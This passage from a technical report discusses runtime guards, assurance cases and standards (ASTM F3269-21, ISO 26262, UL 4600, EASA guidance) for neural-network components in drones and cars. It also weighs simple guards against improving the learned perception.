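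The template includes three types of guard. An environment guard detects unsuitable conditions, for example by using a drone's light sensor to detect when it is too dark to fly. A health guard checks for signs that the network is unreliable. It can, for example, make 100 altered copies of an image, changing mostly the features that influenced the network's answer. If the network gives the same answer for 93 of them, the confidence score is 0.93. The network can give the same wrong answer for every copy of an unfamiliar object, so this test may miss such objects and cannot replace an environment guard. A behaviour guard checks the output against fixed limits, such as a maximum speed in bad weather. It may not react if the output changes erratically but stays within those limits.

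The template restricts machine learning to the sensor, so that conventional methods can support the claims about guards and recovery. Engineers using it also record "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt a claim. The following table applies some of them to the fenced drone, with invented examples.

| Doubt | Example | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| The guard sometimes takes too long | It needs 2 seconds instead of 0.5, and the drone flies 30 metres further | Simplify the guard, and raise an alarm when it falls behind |
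| Guard and controller share a cause of failure | Both rely on satellite navigation | Give the guard a different type of input, or allow for the dependence in the calculation |
| Components receive conflicting data | A faulty receiver sends different positions to the guard and the recovery software | State which faults can occur, and design the system to tolerate them |
| An overcautious guard creates danger | The drone turns back into the path of another drone | Analyse false alarms and missed hazards for the whole operation |
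| Tests leave out part of the envelope | Nobody has tested the recovery manoeuvre in a strong tailwind | Test more, or forbid flights in such wind |
| The software differs from the design | A purchased library rounds coordinates | Require stricter verification |

The answers vary in strength. More testing helps only if the engineers know what to test. Forbidding flights in strong wind narrows the claim, but it may be the quickest way to make the claim true.

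Whether failures are independent is one of the harder questions to answer. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each detect 90 percent of objects, a majority vote detects 99.1 percent. But all five sensors might miss the same 5 percent of objects because nothing like them was in the training data. If each sensor still detects 90 percent overall and the remaining errors are independent, the vote detects only about 94.9 percent, missing more than five times as many objects. The engineers would therefore need evidence that no such group of objects exists, or a justified limit on its size.

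The performance figures available for learned sensors can also be far below what a safety case needs. Bloomfield and colleagues give examples of claims that were plausible in 2021, such as that a system identifies 80 percent of pedestrians visible for at least a second, or that a guard using satellite positions removes 80 percent of false traffic-light detections. Sensors have probably improved since then, but a claim of one accident in many millions of hours would still need much stronger evidence.

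An assurance case also needs checking after deployment. Engineers can monitor safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether smaller claims in the case still hold. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the main claim is that a car will not hit pedestrians, and a smaller claim is that it stays at least a metre away from them. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, something is probably wrong with the design or the assurance case. Operators can learn this before anyone gets hurt, but only if the cars detect the pedestrians.

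### What the standards require

The standard closest to the designs in this report is ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which ASTM lists as active. It was written for drones and covers any "complex function", including a neural network, that engineers have not developed by accepted aviation methods. An input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions surround the complex function. Engineers must develop these surrounding components to the level of rigour that a safety assessment requires.

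Several of the requirements enforce separation. The switch may accept instructions only from the safety monitor, so the neural network cannot put itself back in control. The recovery function may use only assured data, which it gets from the input manager. The designer also has to measure every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery and show that the system can tolerate it.

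In this report, "coverage" means a share of hazards, but ASTM uses it to mean the region of operation where at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one recovery function works. Suppose the drone's monitor works wherever there is satellite reception, and engineers have verified its recovery manoeuvre in winds of up to 12 m/s. The drone may then fly only where it has reception and the wind is no stronger than 12 m/s. A parachute verified for winds of up to 18 m/s would extend this region.

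The standard is less strict about independence. It only recommends partitioning, which keeps a fault in one component from spreading to others, and makes it optional to use different methods or inputs for several monitors. It also allows the input manager to accept unassured data and turn it into assured data through checks, such as whether a compass reading lies between 0 and 360 degrees and fits the aircraft's recent movements. Such checks can detect a broken compass, but they would not reveal that a camera network has missed a pedestrian.

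The 2021 edition also lets developers upgrade the complex function after certification with minimal recertification. This makes sense for the fenced drone as long as a new network cannot exceed the speed and acceleration that engineers assumed. If a guard's coverage of hazards depends on the controller, developers would have to test the two together again after an upgrade.

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, is the main standard on hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics in cars. It lets engineers divide a safety requirement between two components and develop each less rigorously than they would a single component, but only if the two are sufficiently independent. Engineers must analyse whether one cause could disable both and whether a fault in one could spread to the other. A guard that shares the controller's local model would have difficulty meeting the independence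 condition.

Aslam and colleagues object that ISO 26262 assumes complete and precise requirements, which nobody can write for recognising a pedestrian in an image. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, supplements ISO 26262 for AI components, but in 2026 Aslam and colleagues still saw no standard procedure in the car industry for arguing that learned perception is safe.

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2023), now in its third edition, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It addresses how to build and evaluate the safety argument, and developers can choose the architecture. A developer who claims that a guard is independent therefore has to defend that claim in the argument. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, UL 4600 also has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators.

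European aviation rules for AI are still at the proposal stage. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, opened its first consultation on them in November 2025 (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). It planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 meeting, EASA (2026) still listed the first proposal and a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper among its main guidance. EASA's concept paper on machine learning that assists or works with people has separate objectives for "AI safety risk mitigation". Developers in Europe can follow this guidance, but it does not yet set a binding rule on how independent a guard must be.

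### The case for improving the learned component instead

Critics of simple guards argue that passengers would not accept a car that often brakes hard for no good reason, and that better perception would detect more dangers and detect them sooner. They conclude that developers should put their effort into the learned component.

Arithmetic supports this view for city driving. Suppose an assured guard can avert 40 percent of the hazards that a car's controller creates, because it handles forward collisions but not sideways ones. Adding the guard would prevent 40 percent of the accidents, while halving the controller's hazards would prevent 50 percent. If the guard's false alarms also cause accidents, the net reduction from adding it would be less than 40 percent.

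Hazards come in many forms, but a car has only a few emergency responses, mainly braking and swerving. This partly supports using simple guards, since a guard would only need to choose the right response at the last moment, without identifying every kind of hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby find this acceptable if engineers can assure that the guard will choose correctly, which is difficult at an intersection, where braking may stop the car in another vehicle's path.

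They mainly reply that developers should combine the layers. Better learned components make emergency braking rarer, and the conventional backup still supports the safety claim. In their position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby call improvements to the AI "welcome and necessary" but insufficient, because they don't show how the system will behave in untested situations. They ask regulators to require or reward external monitoring, diversity, partitioning and fail-safe mechanisms, especially in high-risk uses.

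This reply is convincing about how to divide the effort, since a developer can both halve the controller's hazards and add the guard. If the guard still averts 40 percent of the hazards that remain, the accident rate falls by 70 percent. But the reply does not support a strong safety claim for the hazards that the backup cannot avert, which cause all the remaining accidents in this example. The claim for those hazards can be no stronger than the evidence for the learned layers. A developer who needs a stronger claim would have to restrict the service, for instance to fixed routes without crossing traffic, until the backup can handle them.
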